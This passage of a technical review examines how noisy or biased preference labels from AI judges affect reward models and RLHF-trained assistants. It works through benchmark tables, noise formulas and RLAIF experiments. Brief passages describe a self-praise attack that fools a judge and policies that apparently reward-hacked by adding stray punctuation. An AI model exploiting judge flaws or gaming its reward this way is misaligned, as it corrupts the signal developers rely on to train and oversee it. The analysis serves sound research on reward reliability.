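With q = 0.755, the factor 2q − 1 is about 0.51, so the measured difference between two judges is only about half the real one. The self-aligned judge's score of 68.4% would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 86%, and the 72.0% scored by Meta's helpfulness reward model to about 93%, which means the self-aligned judge would make about twice as many real mistakes. The true ratio would be lower if part of the reward model's lead comes from having learned the crowdworkers' habits.

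### One pretrained model at several stages

Benchmarks with known answers avoid much of this noise. *RewardBench* (2024) contains prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse response. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the model has to find one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. The six domains are factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, "focus" (whether the response answers the user's question) and "ties" (whether the model scores several correct answers all above the wrong ones, without large gaps between the correct ones). The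 factual accuracy labels are less independent than the others, because they come from two language models that had to agree.

Malik and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to separating the effects of SFT from those of preference training. The Tülu 3 family includes versions of Llama 3.1 8B after SFT, after DPO, and after the final stage, reinforcement learning. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct starts from the same pretrained model but was trained with a different recipe.

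The researchers trained reward models from each version on two sets of preference data. One held 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o for Tülu 3, and the other held 80,000 pairs that the Skywork project had selected from existing datasets. They report the best score they found for each combination:

| Starting model | Both datasets | Tülu data only | Skywork data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | – | – |
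| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 68.2 | 63.5 | 66.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 62.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 69.4 | 70.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B after SFT | 72.2 | 66.2 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1 | – | – |

With both datasets together, starting from the SFT version instead of the pretrained model added 3.3 points. The later stages added only another 0.5, and with either dataset alone they lowered the result by 0.7 to 1.5 points. These results show no sign that preference training gave the model a better basis for judging. The researchers did most of their early tuning on the SFT version, which may have favoured it slightly.

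The choice of recipe mattered more. The reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 4.1 points higher than the best one built on a Tülu model of the same size, or about 2.3 points higher without the ties domain. Meta's recipe also includes preference training, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the recipe helped. Size had a similar effect, with the 70-billion-parameter versions scoring 3.3 to 4.0 points higher than the matching small ones. Even so, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct narrowly beat the one built on the SFT version of Tülu 3 70B.

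These models were all trained on many comparisons before the test, whereas a prompted judge gets no such training. That training may have taught the SFT version what DPO had already taught the others, especially since Tülu's DPO stage used the same preference data as one of the two datasets. Preference training could therefore matter more for a prompted judge than this table suggests.

None of these studies reports a clean test, which would involve prompting the three Tülu versions as judges, without further training, on the same helpfulness pairs. The nearest result is still from HHH Eval, where LLaMA-2-Chat judged one more pair correctly than its pretrained model.

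### Large chat models as judges

Malik and colleagues tested prompted judges on the same benchmark. They had each one either pick the best of the four responses or rate each response separately, and reported whichever method worked better. The scores below include the best reward model for comparison:

| Model | Average | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Maths | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
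| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 as a judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge | 75.4 | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 92.1 |

A reward model with 8 billion parameters beat three leading chat models on average. Gemini was 12 points better than the reward model in maths, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that judges do better on problems they can solve. The reward model led Gemini by 18 points on focus, the domain closest to following the user's request. General ability seems to help most when the judge has to work out an answer, while training on comparisons seems to help more when it has to notice that a fluent response misses the question.

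These judges date from the first half of 2025, and developers have released much more capable models since. Results from 2026 are hard to compare with theirs because studies use RewardBench 2 differently. Mukherjee and Sitaram showed their judges only two responses at a time, so guessing scored 50%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) keeps the benchmark's choice among four responses but drops the ties domain and sets aside 500 prompts for developing written judging guides, leaving 1,263 for testing. On Anthropic's crowdworker pairs, Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges averaged only 58.2%. Most judges in use in 2026 are chat models with preference training, which evidently doesn't guarantee high agreement with people about helpfulness.

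### Recovering a preference from token probabilities

All of these judges answer a question about two responses, but a model that has only learned to imitate might be able to tell good responses from bad even if its answers don't show it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model, which a developer can extract without further training.

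Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's behaviour and works out what reward the expert must be pursuing. Li and colleagues show that next-token prediction solves one version of this problem. Let s_h be the prompt plus the first h − 1 tokens of the response, and let a_h be the next token. The recovered reward for that token is

$$\hat r(s_h,a_h)=\alpha\log\hat\pi(a_h\mid s_h)+V(s_h)-V(s_{h+1})$$

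Here π̂ is the model's probability for the token, α is a scaling constant, and V summarizes how much reward the model expects from that point on. When we add up the rewards for a whole response, each V term cancels against the next, and only the one for the prompt remains. Two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x share that term, so the difference between their rewards is

$$\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)=\alpha\big[\log\hat\pi(y_1\mid x)-\log\hat\pi(y_2\mid x)\big]$$

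By this measure, the better response is the one the model was more likely to write. That makes sense if the training text came from experts who nearly always wrote good responses, an assumption that the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states explicitly. Carefully chosen SFT examples may come close to meeting this assumption, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) makes a similar argument for SFT in particular. Ordinary web text doesn't come close, and if it repeats the myth that bats are blind more often than the correction, the recovered reward may favour the myth.

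Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the recovered preferences can be from the expert's. For responses of H tokens, the gap between the two preference probabilities is at most αHε/2, where ε is the largest difference in log-probability between model and expert on any token. With α = 1 and 200 tokens, this limit is uninformative unless the model's probability for every token is within about 1% of the expert's. The actual gap could be much smaller than the limit.

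Adding up log-probabilities would favour short responses. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a response of 100 tokens scores −69 and one of 300 tokens scores −208. The researchers gave later tokens less weight, reasoning that earlier tokens influence later ones, and this also reduces the advantage of short responses. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style and length of responses, every token from the 50th onwards counted 3% as much as the first. This weighting makes the verdict depend heavily on how a response begins. It also means the V terms no longer cancel, so the experiment doesn't test quite the same quantity as the theorem. The researchers used different weights on another benchmark, so they may have tuned the weights to the tests.

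They compared this reward with three ways of prompting the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge:

| Method | Average | Chat | Maths | Code | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered reward | 70.2 | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 49.4 |
| Judge asked whether one response is good | 64.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 57.8 |
| Judge asked to compare two responses | 61.4 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Judge asked for a score from 1 to 10 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 15.5 | 57.7 |
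| Skywork reward model (8B) | 70.1 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 46.6 |

The recovered reward did far better than the prompted judges on chat, and its average score matched that of a reward model trained on preferences. But it scored below all three judges on the hard pairs, where the worse response is written in a more elaborate style.

The prompted judges were also a weak baseline. Under the comparison prompt, a tie counts as a win for response 1, and Li and colleagues don't mention reversing the order of the responses. The 15.5% on code is so far below chance that the test probably counted equal scores as errors. On a second benchmark, the recovered reward had a much smaller lead, averaging 59.3% against 56.9% for the comparing judge.

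The researchers call these results initial, and some of the figures are inconsistent. The average over subjects should equal the average over difficulty levels, and it does for the trained reward models in their table. For the recovered reward, however, the two averages are 71.5% and 70.2%. For the judge that gave scores from 1 to 10, they are 40.9% and 53.1%, and neither matches the published 44.2%.

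The recovered reward responded to instructions, unlike the self-aligned judge in SALMON, whose choices hardly changed with the criterion. It picked the response preferred in academic settings on 76.9% of pairs when the system prompt was written for academics, but on only 30.4% when the prompt was for entertainment.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) takes a less favourable view of such rewards. It describes a language model as first turning the text so far into a list of numbers that represents it, then converting that list into a probability for each possible next token. A reward built from these probabilities depends on the exact words, so "£50" and "fifty pounds" can receive quite different rewards in the same sentence. A conventional reward model calculates its score from that list of numbers instead, so it can more easily treat the two alike.

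The choice of test model is a larger problem for the dispute about weak judges. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already had preference training, while the theory concerns models trained only to predict the next token. An SFT or self-aligned model may contain an equally good reward, but Li and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of any such model.

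## How wrong labels change the reward model

Every judge gets some labels wrong, and the data doesn't show which ones. Random errors shrink the gap between the reward model's scores for better and worse responses, but the better response usually still scores higher. Errors that correlate with a feature such as length can make the reward model score the worse response higher.

### What random flips do to the scores

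Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the standard model of label noise. It starts from a reliable annotator, who would choose response 1 with probability p. Something then reverses each label with probability e, the flip rate, which is below one half and the same for every pair. Response 1 ends up as the labelled winner if the annotator chose it and the label survived, or if the annotator chose response 2 and the label flipped:

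$$q=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=(1-2e)\,p+e$$

Suppose that p = 0.9 and e = 0.3. Then q = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.66. The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals q, so the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.66/0.34), which also happens to be 0.66. Correct labels would have taught it a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The same flip rate affects other pairs as follows:

| True preference p | Gap from correct labels | Observed preference q | Gap from noisy labels |
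|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). So q is above one half whenever p is, and with enough data the reward model still ranks every pair in the same order. But the gaps shrink unevenly. The closest pair in the table keeps about 40% of its gap, while the clearest keeps 18%. No matter how clear a preference is, its gap can't exceed ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

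This uneven shrinking makes the labels inconsistent when three or more responses share a prompt. If A beats B with p = 0.9 and B beats C with p = 0.9, the noisy labels imply a score gap of 0.66 for each pair, which puts A ahead of C by 1.33. But the noisy labels comparing A and C directly imply a gap of only 0.82. The reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't fit all three comparisons exactly.

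Real errors are probably more common on close pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who label a pair correctly with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true score gap and β sets the annotator's quality. With β = 0.5, they label a pair correctly 55% of the time when the gap is 0.4 and 88% of the time when it is 4. This noise is much milder than uniform flips, because the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the learned gap is βΔ. Every gap therefore halves, and the conflict between A, B and C disappears.

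### Working back from accuracy to error

Because some of the human labels are wrong too, a judge with 68% accuracy may have a flip rate well below 32%. Let a be the judge's measured accuracy and h the error rate of the human labels. If the two sets of mistakes are independent, the earlier formula for accuracy on noisy labels becomes

$$2a-1=(1-2e)(1-2h)$$

Suppose two people agree on 75% of pairs, near the middle of the 73–77% estimated for the Reddit summaries. If they are equally reliable, (1 − 2h)² = 0.5, so each person's error rate h is about 15%. For a judge with a measured accuracy of 68%, 1 − 2e = 0.36/0.707 = 0.51, so the judge's real error rate e is about 25%.

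The correction can go badly wrong if its assumptions fail. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants compared responses from the Anthropic data and agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. With that figure, the formula gives a negative error rate for a judge that agrees with 68% of the labels. The participants and the original crowdworkers evidently weren't equally reliable judges making independent mistakes.

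Shared mistakes push the estimate in the other direction. If the judge and the annotators are both misled by confident falsehoods, they will agree on pairs that both got wrong, and the judge will look more accurate than it is. A correlation of only 0.18 between their errors would raise the estimate in the 75% example from 25% to 33%, cancelling the correction.

### How many extra labels a weaker judge needs

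If random errors leave the order intact, a developer can make up for them with more labels. The number needed depends on how much each label reveals about the true gap Δ, which statisticians measure as Fisher information. Doubling the information per label halves the number of labels needed for the same precision. For one noisy label,

$$I(\Delta)=\frac{\big[(1-2e)\,p\,(1-p)\big]^2}{q\,(1-q)}$$

For a close pair, p and q are both near one half, so the information is approximately (1 − 2e)²/4, which falls as e rises towards one half.

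On the Reddit summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 judge agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs and the largest on 78.0%. If these accuracies are 1 − e, then 1 − 2e is 0.254 for the small judge and 0.56 for the large one. The squares are 0.065 and 0.314, so the small judge needs about 4.9 times as many labels as the large one. Mistakes by the human annotators don't change this ratio if they are independent of the judges' mistakes, because the factor 1 − 2h cancels. On clearer pairs with p = 0.9, the ratio rises to about 5.8.

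Chowdhury and colleagues derive a bound for direct preference optimization (DPO) with the same factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². They assume a simplified class of policies and a starting model whose responses cover the relevant range well.

Collecting 4.9 times as many labels is affordable when each costs cents, but the figure assumes that the errors in the extra labels are independent. Asking the same judge about the same pair again will usually repeat the same mistake, so the developer needs new pairs. Extra labels also don't help with systematic errors.

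Experiments with artificial noise broadly support the idea that random errors average out. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, but the trend found with noiseless labels persisted with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts the same trend for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons, which the paper suggests are needed for the noise to average out.

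*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the labels in a human preference dataset with arbitrary ones. About half of the arbitrary labels would be right by chance, so roughly a quarter of all the labels were wrong. The reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 75.7% on RewardBench, compared with 53.2% when every label was arbitrary. Its safety scores fell less than its scores in other categories, perhaps because the original safety preferences were clearer.

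### When the errors favour one feature

Once the responses are shuffled, position bias acts like random noise with a uniform flip rate. Suppose that a judge mislabels 10% of pairs when the first response is better and 40% when the second is. If each position holds the better response half the time, the equivalent uniform rate is 25%. *ROPO* (2024) points out that this equivalence holds because swapping the two responses also swaps the correct label, and *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves it under stated conditions.

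Shuffling can't do the same for length, because a long response stays long wherever it appears. Let e_S be the judge's flip rate when the annotator would choose the shorter response, and e_L its flip rate when the annotator would choose the longer one. If p is now the probability that the annotator prefers the shorter response, the judge's labels favour it with probability

$$q=(1-e_S)\,p+e_L\,(1-p)$$

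A judge with e_S = 0.60 and e_L = 0.05 mislabels 60% of pairs where people prefer the shorter response and 5% of pairs where they prefer the longer one. If people choose the shorter response half the time overall, the judge is wrong on 32.5% of pairs, and an ordinary accuracy test would score it at 67.5%. On pairs where people prefer the shorter response with probability p = 0.8, the judge picks it with probability q = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.33. The learned gap is then −0.71, so the reward model prefers the longer response. If the judge had the same overall error rate but flipped labels at random, q would be 0.605, and the reward model would still prefer the shorter response.

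In this example, collecting more labels from the biased judge makes the problem worse. With ten labels on similar pairs, there is about a 7% chance that most favour the shorter response despite the bias. With 100 labels, the chance is below one in 1,000. The reward model becomes more confident in the wrong order because most of the labels support it.

The self-praise attack on SALMON's judge was an extreme case, in which q for the better response was only about 0.2. Training a reward model on that judge's labels would teach it to give self-praise higher scores, however many labels were used.

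### Swapping labels in the Anthropic data

To measure the effect of random errors directly, Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random share of 160,800 training pairs from the Anthropic data, covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, and then trained reward models on the full set. The 8,552 test pairs stayed the same throughout. One set of reward models used DeBERTa-v3-base, a text-reading model with 86 million parameters, and the other used Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion.

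| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, in points | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | – | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% | 0.15 |

As more labels were swapped, accuracy changed little at first, but the reward signal weakened much sooner. Wu measured that signal as the average score gap between the preferred and rejected responses in the test pairs. Based on a fitted curve, the gap halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

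Under the flip formula, the gap on close pairs halves at a flip rate of 25%, and on clearer pairs it halves sooner, at about 19% when p = 0.9. DeBERTa's result is plausible under the formula, but Gemma's comes at a higher flip rate than the formula allows for any pair. The reward models probably hadn't reached the best possible fit, since they went through the data only once. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more noise, but that is hard to conclude from two models that also differ in architecture and learning rate.

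The scores also came to depend more on length, with the correlation rising from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of labels were swapped. At 50% it fell back to 0.15 because the scores had bunched together, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, reached 0.39. Labels swapped half the time don't favour longer responses or any other kind, so this ordering can't have come from them and presumably came from the pretrained model or the training process.

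Random noise can do lasting damage when it shrinks some parts of the reward model's score more than others. Suppose quality is worth a gap of 0.6 in favour of the shorter response, while a quirk of the reward model adds 0.3 to the longer one. With correct labels, the shorter response wins by 0.3. With 30% of labels flipped, the quality gap shrinks to 0.23, and if the quirk doesn't shrink with it, the longer response wins by 0.07. If both had shrunk by the same proportion, the developer could have undone the change by multiplying the scores by a constant.

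In another run, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly eliminated the signal and changed the reward model's ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the swapped pairs had the largest gaps. Wu argues that close pairs supply much of what a reward model learns. The flip formula predicts the opposite, because reversing a pair changes its observed preference far more when p = 0.95 than when p = 0.55. The result is a reason to worry about judges that fail mainly on close pairs, but it needs replication before a developer relies on it.

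### Why accuracy hides the damage

Accuracy depends only on which response the reward model scores higher. Random label noise can shrink the gap between two responses' scores from 2.20 to 0.66 without changing which is higher, so accuracy stays the same while the reward model becomes much less able to distinguish a slightly better response from an excellent one.

Changes in ranking can also cancel out in the accuracy score. With 10% of labels swapped, the reward model reversed the clean model's choice on 11.3% of test pairs but lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. About 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would happen between any two training runs, but accuracy doesn't show how many pairs reversed, whatever the cause. If the earlier estimate of noise in the test labels is right, that noise also hides about half of the real loss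 in accuracy.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found a similar pattern on four preference datasets. They describe reward models as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped, and show that the predicted preferences move towards 50% over that range. "Unaffected" overstates the result, because with 30% flipped the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The lowest figure was for a 7-billion-parameter model on the Anthropic data. If that model's peak accuracy was 70%, it would have fallen to about 55%, close to guessing.

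Smaller gaps can help when the original reward model is overconfident, as it was on UltraFeedback. Flipping 30% of the labels there reduced the average error in the model's predicted probabilities from 0.183 to 0.086.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. When half the labels were swapped, picking no longer gave any benefit. The model trained on those labels still gave its picks higher scores as it had more responses to choose from, which would have misled a developer who watched only those scores.

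Statistical tests can detect when as few as 10% of labels are swapped, but they require a model trained on labels known to be clean, or several training runs, and developers rarely have either. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset went unnoticed for months after release, until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

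A reward model's test accuracy can be misleading when the judge's errors are systematic. If the same judge labels the training and test pairs, a reward model that has learned the judge's bias toward long responses will score very well. Human test labels avoid this, but the length bias shows clearly only if the developer separately checks the pairs where people preferred the shorter response.

### Reward models trained on a judge's labels

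Artificial swaps are random by design, and a real judge's mistakes may not be. Lee and colleagues trained reward models of the same size, PaLM 2 XS, on human labels and on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L. Their accuracies on held-out human preferences, in per cent, were:

| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on PaLM 2 L's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3 | 74.2 |
| Helpfulness | 76.0 | 67.8 |
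| Harmlessness | 72.1 | 69.7 |

The largest difference, 8.2 points, is on helpfulness. If PaLM 2 L had disagreed with the crowdworkers only at random, a reward model trained on more than 40,000 of its labels should have been more accurate than PaLM 2 L. Instead, the reward model scored 67.8%, about the same as PaLM 2 L. It wasn't too small to do better, since the same model reached 76.0% when trained on human labels.

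Most of the disagreement therefore looks systematic, although the judge isn't necessarily wrong. A judge that consistently avoided the crowdworkers' bad habits would also produce a reward model that looked less accurate.

On the summaries, a reward model trained on the smallest judge's labels scored 66.4%, above the judge's own 62.7%. A reward model trained on the largest judge's labels scored 74.2%, below that judge's 78.0%. The judges were 15 points apart, but the reward models were only about 8 points apart. Some of the smallest judge's errors evidently averaged out, which makes sense because that judge so often chose by position.

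Random errors probably don't explain the remaining 8 points. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from the original study of these summaries that doubling the data raised reward-model accuracy by about 1.1 points. Making labels 4.9 times less informative is like halving the data about 2.3 times, which would lower accuracy by about 2.5 points. By this rough calculation, more than half of the difference comes from errors that a larger dataset wouldn't remove. The estimate relies on results from different models, so it could be off by a lot.

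Reward-model accuracy also failed to predict the better policy in one of Lee and colleagues' comparisons. On summaries, the reward model trained on labels from the short prompt was 77.9% accurate, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on labels from the detailed prompt with written reasoning. Yet the detailed prompt's labels agreed better with people and led to the better policy. Accuracy may have been lower with these labels because written reasoning leaves little information in the soft labels.

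### Correcting the loss for noise

A developer who knows the flip rate can build it into the training loss. Chowdhury and colleagues propose

$$\hat{\mathcal L}=\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal L(y^{+},y^{-})-e\,\mathcal L(y^{-},y^{+})}{1-2e}$$

Here 𝓛(y⁺, y⁻) is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with the label as recorded, and 𝓛(y⁻, y⁺) is the loss with the label reversed. With e = 0.3, the formula gives 1.75 times the first minus 0.75 times the second. Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on correct labels, so the learned gaps no longer shrink. A simpler "conservative" loss adds the two terms with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which is the same as giving every recorded winner a soft label of 0.7.

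The researchers flipped 40% of the labels in a set of film review pairs and tested the conservative and corrected losses on them, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. A policy trained with an ordinary reward model earned an average reward of 0.78. The conservative loss raised this to 0.87 and the corrected loss to 0.94, compared with 0.99 when the labels were clean. The researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, and they knew the flip rate because they had set it.

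The correction doesn't recover lost information, so the developer still needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. It also gives every label, right or wrong, a larger effect on training than the ordinary loss does, and relies on similar pairs to cancel the mistakes. The corrected loss on a single pair falls without limit as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, so a large reward model that can memorize its training pairs may score the worse response far above the better one wherever the label is wrong.

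A uniform correction can't remove a preference for length either. With e_S = 0.60, the labels favour the longer response on many pairs where people prefer the shorter one, and a formula that assumes fewer than half of the labels are wrong will restore the size of the gap but leave it in the wrong direction. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained policies on Anthropic data after flipping some pairs according to length. When they flipped 20% or more, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary direct preference optimization. Their own method gives less weight to pairs whose preference margin collapses after a small change to the model, and its accuracy declined more gradually as they flipped more pairs.

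*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, using features such as length. In its tests, the estimates clearly separated flipped pairs from the rest, and the method outperformed methods that assume the same rate for every pair. But the researchers had created the flips, so they could check the estimates against the true probabilities. With a real judge, labels that consistently favour long responses look the same as labels from people who prefer long responses, so a developer needs some trustworthy human choices to tell the two apart.

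## What label quality does to the trained assistant

Random label errors can shrink a reward model's scores without changing which response it prefers, and a policy might learn almost as well from the smaller scores. Testing this requires training assistants on labels of different quality and asking people which assistant they prefer. Lee and colleagues did this with PaLM 2 XS as the policy, comparing versions trained on labels from people, from PaLM 2 L and, for summaries only, from a judge the same size as the policy.

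### Judges 15 points apart, policies three points apart

Evaluators ranked several policies' responses to the same prompt, without ties, and three people rated each set. Reinforcement learning had made the summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to 164 with the large judge's labels and 161 with human labels. Because people may simply favour longer summaries, Lee and colleagues also estimated what the win rates would be for responses of equal length. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first policy named:

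| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge's labels vs SFT only | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| Small judge's labels vs SFT only | 68 | 59 | – | – |
| Human labels vs SFT only | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| Large judge's labels vs human labels | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |
| Small judge's direct scores vs SFT only | 74 | 65 | 66 | – |
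| Small judge's direct scores vs its labels | 60 | 56 | – | – |

The small judge was about 15 points less accurate than the large one, but the policy trained on its labels had a win rate over the SFT policy only three points lower. This three-point difference disappears when summaries are compared at equal length. The length adjustment is rough, because a summary may be longer because it covers more of the post, and then the adjustment removes some real improvement.

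The three-point difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that doesn't show the two policies are equally good. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about zero to six points. The policy trained on human labels had a win rate against the SFT policy 23 points above an even split, so six points would be about a quarter of that margin.

These results count against a strong version of the claim about weak judges, since none of the PaLM 2 judges had been through RLHF. In helpful dialogue, the large judge's labels produced a much less accurate reward model than human labels did, yet evaluators liked the policies trained on the two sets of labels about equally. Perhaps the more accurate reward model had partly learned the habits of Anthropic's crowdworkers, which other evaluators would not value. On harmlessness, 88% of responses from the policy trained on the judge's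 labels were rated harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels, although the judge's labels again produced the less accurate reward model.

In a separate test on summaries, combining human labels with the large judge's labels didn't help. A policy trained on both beat the SFT policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone.

### A policy rewarded by its own starting model

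Lee and colleagues also removed the reward model. In direct RLAIF, the judge reads each response that the policy writes during reinforcement learning and gives it a score from 1 to 10. The reward comes from the average over all ten scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If the judge gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to scores of 6, 7 and 8, then the weighted average, s, is 6.7. The researchers rescale s to between −1 and 1, which gives about 0.27 if the rescaling is linear. A prompted score from 1 to 10 was the least accurate method in the Qwen2.5 experiment on recovered rewards, but the weighted average avoids most of the ties that probably lowered accuracy there.

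For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint that the policy started from. The trained policy beat that checkpoint in 66% of comparisons, slightly more than the 63% reached with the large judge's labels. A model without preference training could therefore label its own responses well enough to improve on them. This judge is closer to a self-aligned judge than the large PaLM 2 model is, although PaLM 2's instruction tuning was probably broader than Self-Align.

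On summaries, evaluators preferred the policy trained directly on the small judge's scores 60% of the time over the one trained on the same judge's labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that training a reward model loses some of the judge's information, and that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses change. The small judge's position bias may also have contributed, since it has no effect when the judge scores one summary at a time.

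An off-the-shelf language model also influenced these results, because the researchers used it to help choose the final version of each policy. They had it compare responses from four high-reward checkpoints with the SFT policy's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. This selection could have removed checkpoints that had learned to exploit the small judge's mistakes.

### A two-point difference that seemed to matter more

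In another experiment, by contrast, evaluators preferred the policy trained on more accurate labels. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 L label the summaries twice, once with the short prompt (76.1% accuracy) and once with the detailed prompt and written reasoning (78.0%). Evaluators preferred the policy trained on the second set of labels 59% of the time, or an estimated 55% at equal length. The researchers caution that they compared only two policies.

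The labels differed in how close they were to 0 or 1, as well as in accuracy. With written reasoning, the detailed prompt probably produced nearly hard labels and larger score gaps in the reward model, which may partly explain the better policy.

This result is also hard to reconcile with the one for the small judge. The policy trained on the short-prompt labels beat the SFT policy 63% of the time, while the policy trained on the small judge's labels, which were 13 points less accurate, beat it 68% of the time. Adjusted for length, both win rates are 59%. The detailed-prompt policy beat the SFT policy 67% of the time in this experiment and 71% in the main one, so win rates can apparently shift by about four points between evaluations. That is more than the three-point gap between the policies trained on the large and small judges' labels.

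### How reinforcement learning can make up for weak labels

The reward models trained on the two judges' labels were already only about eight points apart on summaries, partly because the small judge's position errors averaged out. Reinforcement learning can narrow the gap further. With the training objective that Lee and colleagues used, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,r_\phi(x,y)\Big)$$

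The optimal policy raises or lowers the SFT model's probability for each response according to its reward. With β = 0.05, the reward is multiplied by 19 before it enters the exponential, so small score gaps have large effects. If the SFT model is equally likely to write either of two responses and the reward model scores the better one 0.2 higher, the optimal policy chooses the better one over the other 98% of the time. If label noise halves the gap to 0.1, this falls to 87%. Real training moves the model toward this optimum but stops well short of it.

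The small judge may also have been right on the pairs that mattered most for training. Its consistent verdicts probably came from the easier pairs, where one summary was incoherent or missed the point of the post. A small SFT model probably makes such mistakes often, and a policy can improve a great deal by learning to avoid them, even if it learns no finer distinctions.

Finally, the SFT policy is a weak opponent, and comparisons with it can hide differences between two trained policies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 67% and 63% against the same opponent imply that the first policy should beat the second about 54% of the time. Evaluators preferred the first 59% of the time. For the directly scored policy against the one trained on the small judge's labels, the predicted win rate is 57% and the observed rate is 60%. By the same calculation, the large judge's policy should beat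 the small judge's about 53% of the time. Lee and colleagues don't report that comparison, and the real margin could be wider.

### When weak labels should do more damage

The formula above does not correct for consistent errors. If a bias towards length turns a gap of 0.1 into −0.1, the best policy chooses the better response only 13% of the time, and a larger multiplier lowers that percentage further. Two experiments illustrate the difference between random and consistent errors, although they used different tasks and measures. Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review policy still earned most of its reward when 40% of its labels were randomly flipped. Mukherjee and Sitaram's policy, trained on a judge's verdicts about misleading pairs, matched human labels slightly less often than chance.

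Longer optimization gives the policy more chances to exploit such errors. After reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues' summaries often ended in stray full stops or spaces, whether the labels came from humans or the AI judge. The researchers suspected reward hacking and removed the extra symbols before anyone rated the summaries. These symbols were harmless and easy to remove, but a growing tendency to state falsehoods confidently would be harmful and harder to fix.

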